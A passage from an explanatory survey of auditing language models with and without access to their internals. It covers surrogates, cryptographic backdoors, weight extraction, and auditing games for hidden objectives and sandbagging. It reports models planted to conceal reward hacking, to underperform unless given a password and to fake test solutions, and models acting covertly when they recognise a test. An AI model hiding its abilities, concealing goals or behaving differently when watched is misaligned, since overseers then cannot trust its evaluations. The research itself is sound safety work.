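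Some of the agreement has little to do with the content of the sentences. Deleting the question, for example, tends to make any model less likely to give its original answer. To estimate this effect, the team shuffled one model's deletion effects among sentences that had the same role and position in the prompt and for which both models had given the same answers as before. Across all pairs, shuffling reduced $r^2$ from 0.451 to 0.175. For passage sentences alone, $r^2$ after shuffling was only 0.017, so agreement on these sentences is better evidence that two models use the content similarly. Before shuffling, the $r^2$ for passage sentences was 0.365 between open and closed models.

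Agreement between open and closed models on deletions was lower in the other tests. It was 0.130 when the team deleted single words from BoolQ prompts, and 0.128 on WinoGrande, where the model fills a blank with one of two options. On ANLI, which asks whether one text follows from another, and RACE, a four-way reading test, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.31 on a related measure for tasks with more than two answers. These last figures are less certain because the API often omitted some of the answers, so the team had to estimate the missing values.

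The models agreed even less on the effect of changing the instructions. The team gave all the models ten alternative system prompts on 400 ANLI questions. Average agreement on log-odds rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each new prompt shifted the log-odds was only 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds agreed at 0.840, had an agreement of only 0.095 on the shifts.

### Why agreement on answers can mislead

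A high $r^2$ between two models' log-odds may reflect little more than both models usually answering correctly. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 5 on true statements and −5 on false ones. Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 and vary independently of the other model's. If half the statements are true, the overall $r^2$ is about 0.74, even though it is zero within each group.

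Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o show a milder version of this. Their log-odds had an $r^2$ of 0.66 across all BoolQ prompts, but only 0.42 on prompts whose correct answer was True and 0.35 on those where it was False. Deletion effects are less prone to this problem because each one is the change in a model's log-odds on the same question after the edit. The next table gives the medians for all 55 pairs of models.

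| Prompts | $r^2$ for log-odds | $r^2$ for deletion effects | Pairs with higher agreement on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer True | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer False | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| True, and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| False, and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

When two models both answered correctly, they agreed more on which sentences mattered than on how confident to be, so the common summary of this research, that models agree on the answer but not on why, is too simple. The correlations in the last two rows may be low partly because those rows include only prompts where the two models' log-odds have the same sign, and narrowing the range of values tends to lower a correlation.

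In their ICML 2026 abstract, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying mechanistic findings over to a closed model. In the abstract of the fuller version, they report instead that the gap narrows, and can reverse, once they account for the correct answer. Agreement on log-odds is still a good way to choose between surrogates, because pairs that ranked high on it also ranked high on deletion effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

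### When a surrogate finds the right sentence

Researchers can sometimes use an open model to find the sentence that most influences a closed model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues ranked BoolQ prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the same sentence had the most influence on both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. On the remaining prompts, the most influential sentence was the same for both models only 47% of the time.

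The ranking uses only the surrogate, so an outsider can do it before querying the closed model. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

One important limit is that the surrogate answered True to between 82% and 86% of the prompts in the top third. A passage usually states a true answer in one place, but a false answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, and deletion can't attribute that to a sentence. Another is that the surrogate was poor at explaining mistakes it didn't make itself, and auditors often care most about a model's mistakes. When a hosted model answered wrongly and the surrogate answered correctly, they agreed on the main sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third.

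If the closed model returns logprobs, an outsider can delete sentences from its prompts and measure the effect directly, so the surrogate mainly saves queries. If it returns none, the surrogate would be more useful but harder to check, because the outsider would have to estimate the closed model's probabilities by counting sampled replies.

### The access–validity inversion

Reading attention weights requires full access to a model, while deletion effects can be measured through an API. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention was very similar across open models but gave almost no information about the effects of deletions. They call this the access–validity inversion, because the measurements that needed more access were less valid evidence of what caused the answer.

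The $r^2$ is near zero partly because attention weights can't be negative, while deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds. When the team considered only the size of each effect, the relationship was stronger but still weak, with average attention explaining 19.9% of the variation across all sentences and 13.6% across passage sentences.

Another white-box measurement did much better. Deleting a sentence from the passage moves an open model's last hidden state, and the distance it moved explained 42.5% of the variation in how much the same deletion changed another model's answer. Across all sentences, including those in the system prompt, the distance explained only 10.8%, because deleting part of the system prompt moves the hidden state a long way but barely changes the answer.

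The result is good evidence against the common shortcut of treating similar attention patterns as a sign that two models work the same way. It doesn't show that white-box methods in general are less informative than black-box ones. The team averaged attention over every head and layer, or combined it in similar ways, which hides what any single head does. It left activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders for future work. The comparison also somewhat favored the black-box method, because the team used deletion effects both as that method and as the standard for judging attention.

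### Training an imitation

A surrogate distilled to copy a closed model's behaviour may not share its internal mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer imitation. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. None of DistilGPT-2's heads did the job of the GPT-2 heads that copy the correct name. Yet the attention patterns of matched heads in the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.894 on ordinary text, so similar attention is again weak evidence that two models work the same way.

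The other task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 succeeded 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had almost the same attention pattern as the head in layer 9 of GPT-2 that compares the years.

In these two cases, the mechanism seems to have survived where the behaviour did. That is mildly encouraging for the use of imitations, but DistilGPT-2 had a large advantage because its developers started it from every other layer of GPT-2's weights, which nobody outside the company could do with a closed model. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) warns that a student model can reproduce its teacher's predictions through different mechanisms. In *Circuit Distillation* (2025), researchers tried to transfer the mechanism itself by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match particular attention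 heads in an 8-billion-parameter one, which requires access to the teacher's internals.

### Predicting a reply from unrelated prompts

Researchers can also imitate a model without training another neural network. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty built a matrix with a row for each of about 10,000 prompts. Each column pairs one of about 10,000 possible continuations with one of the 50 most likely tokens to follow it. Each entry is that token's logit after the row's prompt and the column's continuation, minus the average logit.

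These matrices were close to low rank, so a weighted combination of other rows can approximate each row. Suppose that, for every continuation tried so far, the logits after prompt T equal the logits after prompt B plus half the logits after prompt A. If a new continuation gives some token a logit of 4 after A and −1 after B, its logit after T should be about 1. The softmax bottleneck, which comes from the final projection layer, guarantees such combinations only for a single next token, but here the same weights also work as the text grows longer.

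They found this structure in small versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, but did not test a closed model. The singular values fell roughly in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is a value's position in the list. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a fixed rank can achieve a given accuracy however large the matrix becomes. For OLMo 7B, $\alpha$ was 0.536, just above that threshold. For an untrained OLMo model it was 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

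The same weights can generate text. To continue T, the procedure adds the text generated so far to A, B and the other prompts and gets the model's logits after each. It then combines the logits using the fixed weights and samples the next token. This worked on OLMo 1B even when the other prompts were random strings of tokens. The results were closer to the model's real predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were.

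The researchers send T to the model in the step before generation, though not during generation itself. In that earlier step, they find the weights by requesting the logits after T followed by many sample continuations. They expect another model could supply the weights instead, since the relations between prompts were similar across the models they compared, but they left this for future work.

This structure gives outsiders a compact description of behaviour, which is different from an explanation. Golowich and colleagues prove that any model whose logit matrices have rank exactly $d$ has the same output probabilities as a much simpler system with a state $x$ of $d$ numbers:

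$$P(z_t) = \text{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\, x_{t-1}$$

Each new token $z_t$ selects a matrix $A$, which updates the state, and $B$ turns the state into logits. The system has no attention heads or MLPs. If a transformer met the condition exactly, this simpler system would reproduce all its outputs without sharing any of the components that interpretability researchers study.

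### Learning a whole model from its logits

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) then proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn an approximately low-rank model. The algorithm chooses a set of reference prompts and uses combinations of their logits to predict the logits after other texts. It checks those predictions against the real model on sampled continuations. Whenever a check fails, it adds that continuation to the ones it must match and starts again. With a rank of $d$, a check can fail only about $d$ times at each position in the text, so the number of queries grows polynomially.

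The proof assumes that the approximation error falls steeply as the rank $d$ rises, in proportion to $1/d^C$ for some large constant $C$. On OLMo 2 1B, the measured error fell as about $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times as high. On TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, a simplified version of the algorithm with a rank of 4,000 produced readable but faulty sentences, such as "One day was a little girl".

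The algorithm also needs the logits of every token in the vocabulary after any text it chooses. No major commercial API returns that much, although Golowich and colleagues say that this requirement reflects the access common APIs provide. Where an API accepts logit bias, the searches described earlier could recover the missing logits, but they would take many thousands of queries for each of a great many texts.

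## What stays impossible without access to the internals

An auditor who can't get an answer from an API needs to know why. Some questions about a model can't be answered from its outputs at all, and others would take more queries than anyone could feasibly run. Many are just expensive, and a larger budget helps only with those.

### Questions that outputs can't settle

The two small models in the previous section gave the same answer to every input but stored different values along the way, so no experiment on their outputs could tell them apart. Such differences can affect how a model responds to further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that anyone can turn a neural network into a second one that gives the same output for every input but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method,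 which adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The second network is about the same size as the first and one layer deeper.

The trick is to make the network tolerate a change in any single weight. One simple way is to store each weight three times and use the median. If all three copies are 2 and one moves to 2.1, the median is still 2. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each copy moved slightly on its own. The result is zero for every copy, so it doesn't change any of them.

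Someone who can only query these two networks can't tell which one would learn from further training. The theorem therefore rules out any general method for predicting a model's response to fine-tuning from its outputs. It doesn't show that the problem is common, because nobody is likely to build the second kind of network by accident.

### Triggers that queries can't find

A backdoor is a planted mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company secretly sells applicants guaranteed approval, which it arranges by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

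The company can do this with digital signatures. It holds a secret key that turns any message into a signature, and a matching public key lets anyone check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature. The company trains an ordinary classifier, then adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The component overrides the classifier only when the signature is valid.

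If each message had exactly one valid signature of 256 bits, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{77}$ attempts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure, and that no efficient algorithm can detect it by querying the classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it.

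The theorem covers backdoors that a developer plants on purpose. A trigger that a model learned by accident from its training data has no cryptographic protection and might be much easier to find.

With the weights, an inspector might notice the component of this backdoor that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that the developer plants by tampering only with the random numbers used to set up the network. It is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random features, whereas developers train every layer of a language model by gradient descent. The paper left open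 whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

### Limits of cost

Many of the obstacles in earlier sections make a task expensive but not impossible. For example, collecting 4,096 full outputs without logprobs takes 1.5 billion queries. Many attacks are also still possible without access to the internals, but less efficient. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a number of black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

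Suppose an auditor wants to find the one-token change to a 100-token prompt that would do most to make a model comply with a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10 million possible changes, and an API user would have to try them one by one. Someone with the weights can run the model forwards and backwards once to get a gradient that roughly estimates the effect of each change, then test only the most promising ones.

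An API user can find attacks on a closed model with less effort by developing them on an open model first. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

### What the missing operations would reveal

Casper and colleagues gave an early systematic account of which auditing techniques each level of access allows. With queries alone, auditors can run standard tests, write attacks by hand and borrow attacks from open models. If they can also see output probabilities, they can guide their attacks somewhat better. Any technique that reads activations, uses gradients or changes weights requires more access than either of these.

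One example is a model that may adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with API access can add "I'm a conservative" or "I'm a liberal" to a set of prompts and compare the replies. If the replies differ in a way that flatters the user, the auditor has found the problem. Otherwise, the result covers only the prompts tested, and the model may still adjust its answers to others. With access to the internals, the auditor could run five further tests.

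Without access to the internals, an auditor can't train a probe to detect the user's politics from the hidden states of the model's middle layers. If those states contained no trace of this information, the model couldn't be acting on it. Showing that would be stronger evidence than any number of matching replies, but a single failed probe wouldn't be enough, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read. A successful probe would show only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

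**Patching activations.** With access to the internals, an auditor could test whether the model uses information about the user's politics by copying a hidden state from the conservative user's run into the liberal user's run. If the reply changes to match the one the conservative user got, the copied state carries something the model acts on. Repeating the test at different layers and positions would show where the model carries it.

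With access to the hidden states, an auditor could steer the model by adding a "conservative user" direction on prompts that never mention politics. This would test what happens when the model infers a user's politics from subtler clues, without the auditor having to guess those clues.

With access to gradients, an auditor could search for the wording that changes the reply most. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box searches often find attacks in natural language, while white-box searches tend to find strings that no person would write, so using only one misses failures that the other would catch. The auditor could also search for small changes to the hidden states that produce the bad behaviour. If there are none, that result covers many possible prompts at once.

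If fine-tuning on a few examples brings back a behaviour that safety training seemed to have removed, the training had only suppressed it. The studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that a small number of harmful examples could undo safety training almost entirely. This test doesn't always require the weights, since some providers, including OpenAI with GPT-3.5, have offered fine-tuning through an API.

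Much of the evidence in 2024 concerned individual techniques, many of them tested on image classifiers. Researchers have since compared whole audits with and without access to the internals, and the results are more mixed than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests.

### The 2025 auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and challenge other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known game run at Anthropic. The model in that game had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it was trained. The model first read invented documents about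 a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed. This is weak evidence for the value of internals, because only one team lacked them and it also lacked the training data.

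Later work suggests the data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them sparse autoencoders. The agents could succeed when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

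A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Agents with this tool could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. When agents could search the pretraining data, they did well without either tool.

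The comparison slightly favours the new tool, because the team revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The tool helped the agents connect the model's odd behaviours to a common cause, which is often unclear from the outputs alone. It didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours, which agents can discover by asking for recipes and reading the replies.

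### Catching a model that hides its abilities

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A red team trained five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team then tried to identify those two. The red team could also give the models harmless quirks to confuse the investigation.

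In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the hidden states. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, and it judged two correctly.

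The red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model. If the imitation were perfect, nobody could tell a sandbagger from a weak model by querying it unless they found the password. This is similar to the cryptographic backdoor, although an ordinary password might be easier to guess than a signature.

Probes worked better than black-box methods and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model. But they also gave false alarms on honest models, partly because the red team had taught some models to use double negatives. The blue team found the probes' results hard to interpret and calibrate.

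Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes also improved the honest models, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough if an evaluator only wants to know what a model can do. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform strategically.

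### Benchmarks where black-box tools did better

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appeared in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

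The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made 10 guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
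| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with chosen words. These tools barely helped the agent until a second model generated many varied prompts for them.

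White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models whose developers had taught the behaviour through descriptive documents and used the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools did worse than ordinary chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One problem was that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

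The agent also failed to make good use of some evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and didn't discover that the model was faking solutions to programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better auditor might have done more with the same evidence.

The black-box results are less encouraging for API users than they look. Text completion and user persona sampling require control over the markers that a chat interface puts around each message, which many commercial APIs don't offer. An outsider with an ordinary chat API is closer to the 35.5% in the table. AuditBench's tools also didn't include fine-tuning, the most useful operation in the sandbagging game.

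### When the model's own explanation is enough

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) investigated when access to a model's internals adds anything to the model's own explanations. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as whether to buy a car given its age, colour and other details. The right answer depended on one to four of the ten. Some models were also trained to explain their rule correctly, some were trained to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it at all.

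An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then tried to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Extra information | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
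| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself correctly, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. Plain gradients added just under 3 points in all three groups. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never beat the agent with no extra information by more than half a point.

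Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new case $X$, $D$ the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The greatest possible gain in accuracy from adding $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what the other three already do. If the explanation gives the complete rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. Studies that don't first try asking the model can therefore give an interpretability tool credit for information that was available anyway.

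Most of the unsuccessful tools reflected which pieces of information were in the prompt rather than which ones determined the answer. Attention patterns had a similar weakness in the surrogate comparisons. Relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100 at identifying the pieces that mattered, compared with 61.6 for the agent alone. Its advantage was smaller in the final predictions because the agent also had to work out exact thresholds.

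The last row of the table shows results for a program with no access to internals. It was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree, and it searched for trees that fitted the ten examples. When explanations were false, it did almost as well as relevance patching. Knowing the form of the answer can help about as much as access to the internals, though real auditors rarely know that form.

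*Pando* suggests that black-box audits work best on models that are open about their reasons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this with medical models that had planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often black-box auditing found it (correlation 0.79). Black-box audits may therefore work less well on the models that most need them, because those models may reveal less about their reasons.

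All these results come from behaviours that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's performance on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find in a model's internals, so the benchmarks could overstate what white-box tools would achieve on a commercial model.

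### When a model recognises the test

The strongest recent argument for white-box access concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that a model which behaves well only because it recognises a test could look safe to an auditor and act differently in real use. Running more black-box tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

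Apollo had some evidence from a joint project with OpenAI on covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. Removing speculation about being tested from o3's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such speculation lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API user can't run these experiments on a model that hides its reasoning.

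Editing the reasoning also misses anything the model doesn't write down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a 0.8% rate of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning, but a 6.5% rate of unspoken awareness in the hidden states. Anthropic's researchers detected the unspoken awareness using probes and a tool that turns activations into words.

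Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. They took 50 tokens from each reply, generated a description for each token, and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the work, reports signs of awareness on 26% of those problems and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

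These percentages are rough, because nobody can check what a model really recognises and the count depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. On a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, the tool detected less awareness than the model had stated openly. But the percentages changed as expected when the researchers made tests more realistic or changed the hidden states.

To change the model's hidden states, researchers compared its activations on two similar prompts, only one of which included a statement that it was being tested, and used the difference as a steering vector. Subtracting this vector reduced the signs that the model was aware of being tested, and adding it increased them.

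An auditor can use the same procedure to check a behavioural test. If the model behaves worse after the auditor subtracts the vector, some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Apollo reports that Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Adding any vector to the hidden states can disturb a model, so the result needs a control, such as a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

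Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests. This is a reasonable precaution, but it goes further than the evidence. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, in six of nine alignment tests, even without steering. Apollo also carries out evaluations for AI developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

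API users can try to reduce the problem by rewriting test prompts to sound more like real requests. When Anthropic did this for eleven tests, the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all of them. An outsider can see whether the rewrite changes the model's behaviour, but can't tell whether the model still recognises the prompt as a test.

### The case for testing behaviour

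*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, and that auditors often don't need every other kind of access. Querying a system provides direct evidence of its behavior, which is what harms people. Training data or code can only suggest how the finished system might behave, because the same data can produce very different models. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap and keep working when a developer changes the architecture.

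Black-box testing is like crash-testing a car, while someone with the weights can also inspect every part. But black-box testing has the advantage of covering the finished product, including filters and hidden instructions that an auditor might miss by studying the weights alone.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The o3 experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it classifies the situation as a test. Cen and Alur do acknowledge that black-box audits miss some things, including the developer's intentions, and that some audits need more access.

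Evidence from internals can be wrong too, as the false alarms and false confessions above show. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check them by other means.

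In one case, researchers combined prompt tests with evidence from the model's internals. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, which looked like a possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". An API user could have run that test. Descriptions of the hidden states, which require access to the internals, suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

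## How auditors could examine internals without taking the weights

Developers worry that an auditor who can read or change a model's hidden states could also copy the model. For some internal signals the worry is justified, because an auditor could use basic algebra to recover the weights from them.

### How activations give away weights

Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a secret 2 × 2 matrix, $A$. An auditor sees the layer turn (1, 1) into (3, 2) and (2, 1) into (4, 5). The inputs differ by (1, 0) and the outputs by (1, 3), so the first column of $A$ must be (1, 3). Subtracting that from the first output gives the second column, (2, −1), so the auditor can work out all four weights from two examples.

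For a larger layer, the auditor places the inputs side by side in a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a matrix $Y$, so that $Y = AX$. With at least as many linearly independent examples as the layer has inputs, least squares gives

$$\hat{A} = YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}$$

To calculate the weights of a linear layer with 4,096 inputs, an auditor needs 4,096 independent examples of its inputs and outputs, or one more if the layer also adds a constant vector. Every token in a prompt supplies an example, so one long document could be enough. If the layer also has 4,096 outputs, the auditor can calculate all 16.8 million of its weights from these examples.

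Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that an auditor could recover by seeing both their inputs and their outputs. Nonlinear steps stopped the API attacks at the final projection layer, but they don't protect a matrix when both sides of it are visible. The final layer also becomes easier to extract, because someone who sees both the last hidden state $h$ and the logits can solve $\text{logits} = Wh$ for $W$ itself, not just $W$ up to an unknown change of coordinates.

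If real activations don't vary in some directions, least squares can't determine the weights in those directions. But a copy that is wrong only there would behave almost identically on similar text.

Gradients can leak weights even faster. A token's logit is its row of $W$ multiplied by $h$, so the gradient of that logit with respect to $h$ is the row itself, which contains 4,096 weights. Overwriting activations is just as revealing, because an auditor who sets a layer's input to (1, 0, 0, …) can read the first column of the layer's weight matrix from the output.

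An auditor who sees only the running sum between layers has a harder problem, because each layer's contribution passes through nonlinear steps. Internal signals still help. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) studies how to assemble partly recovered weight directions into a complete network. Several stages of its method use gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers, so the paper calls its experiments "assisted extraction".

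### Sending the analysis to the model

Auditors could run their analysis on the developer's servers and receive only the result. This is a form of structured access, in which outsiders can run agreed operations on a model but can't download it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed that developers build research APIs for this purpose. They reviewed published safety research, interviewed AI researchers and sorted the access that researchers use into five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information such as training data. Inspecting and modifying internals includes running the researcher's own functions on internal values.

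The core features Bucknall and Trager recommended include logits, control over sampling, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models, but not hidden states. Such an API would make it much easier to measure log-odds, but it wouldn't support a probe or a patching experiment. They found that evaluators at the time mostly needed sampling, and they expected access to internals to become essential if interpretability methods matured. Casper and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that auditors could use some white-box tools through an API while the parameters stayed on the developer's servers.

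Software for this already runs on open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a Python library, NNsight, and a remote service, NDIF, that runs experiments written with it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hidden state shows that the user is conservative:

1. The auditor writes code that takes the hidden state at layer 20, multiplies it by a probe's weights and saves the score.
2. NNsight converts the code into an intervention graph, which is a list of the operations and the points in the model where they apply, and sends it to NDIF.
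3. NDIF runs the model and the graph together. For a large model, several processors each hold a slice of the weights and receive the whole graph.
4. The auditor downloads the values that the code marked for saving, in this case a single number instead of a hidden state with thousands.

*eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same design.

Users of these services save only the score for convenience. The models are open, so it wouldn't matter if they saved every activation. The developer of a closed model would have to restrict what users could save and track everything an auditor had learned across all requests, because a limit on each request wouldn't be enough. An auditor who ran 4,096 different probes on the same prompt could solve the resulting 4,096 equations for the full hidden state. Returning only yes or no wouldn't prevent this, because the auditor could move the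 probe's threshold and find each score by binary search, just as API users find logits by adjusting a bias.

Research APIs also let the developer decide which operations to offer, unless a regulator can demand more. In the EU, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) covers the technical means of access for official evaluations. The developer could run the analysis on a different model without the auditor knowing.

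The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer who sees the submitted code and prompts learns what the auditor is looking for and could train the model to pass the audit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

### Working on the developer's premises

Auditors can instead go to the developer's offices and use its machines. There they can explore freely and question the engineers, while the developer checks any files or notes before the auditors take them away. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries already use for such visits, including document-review rooms, escorts, personnel screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

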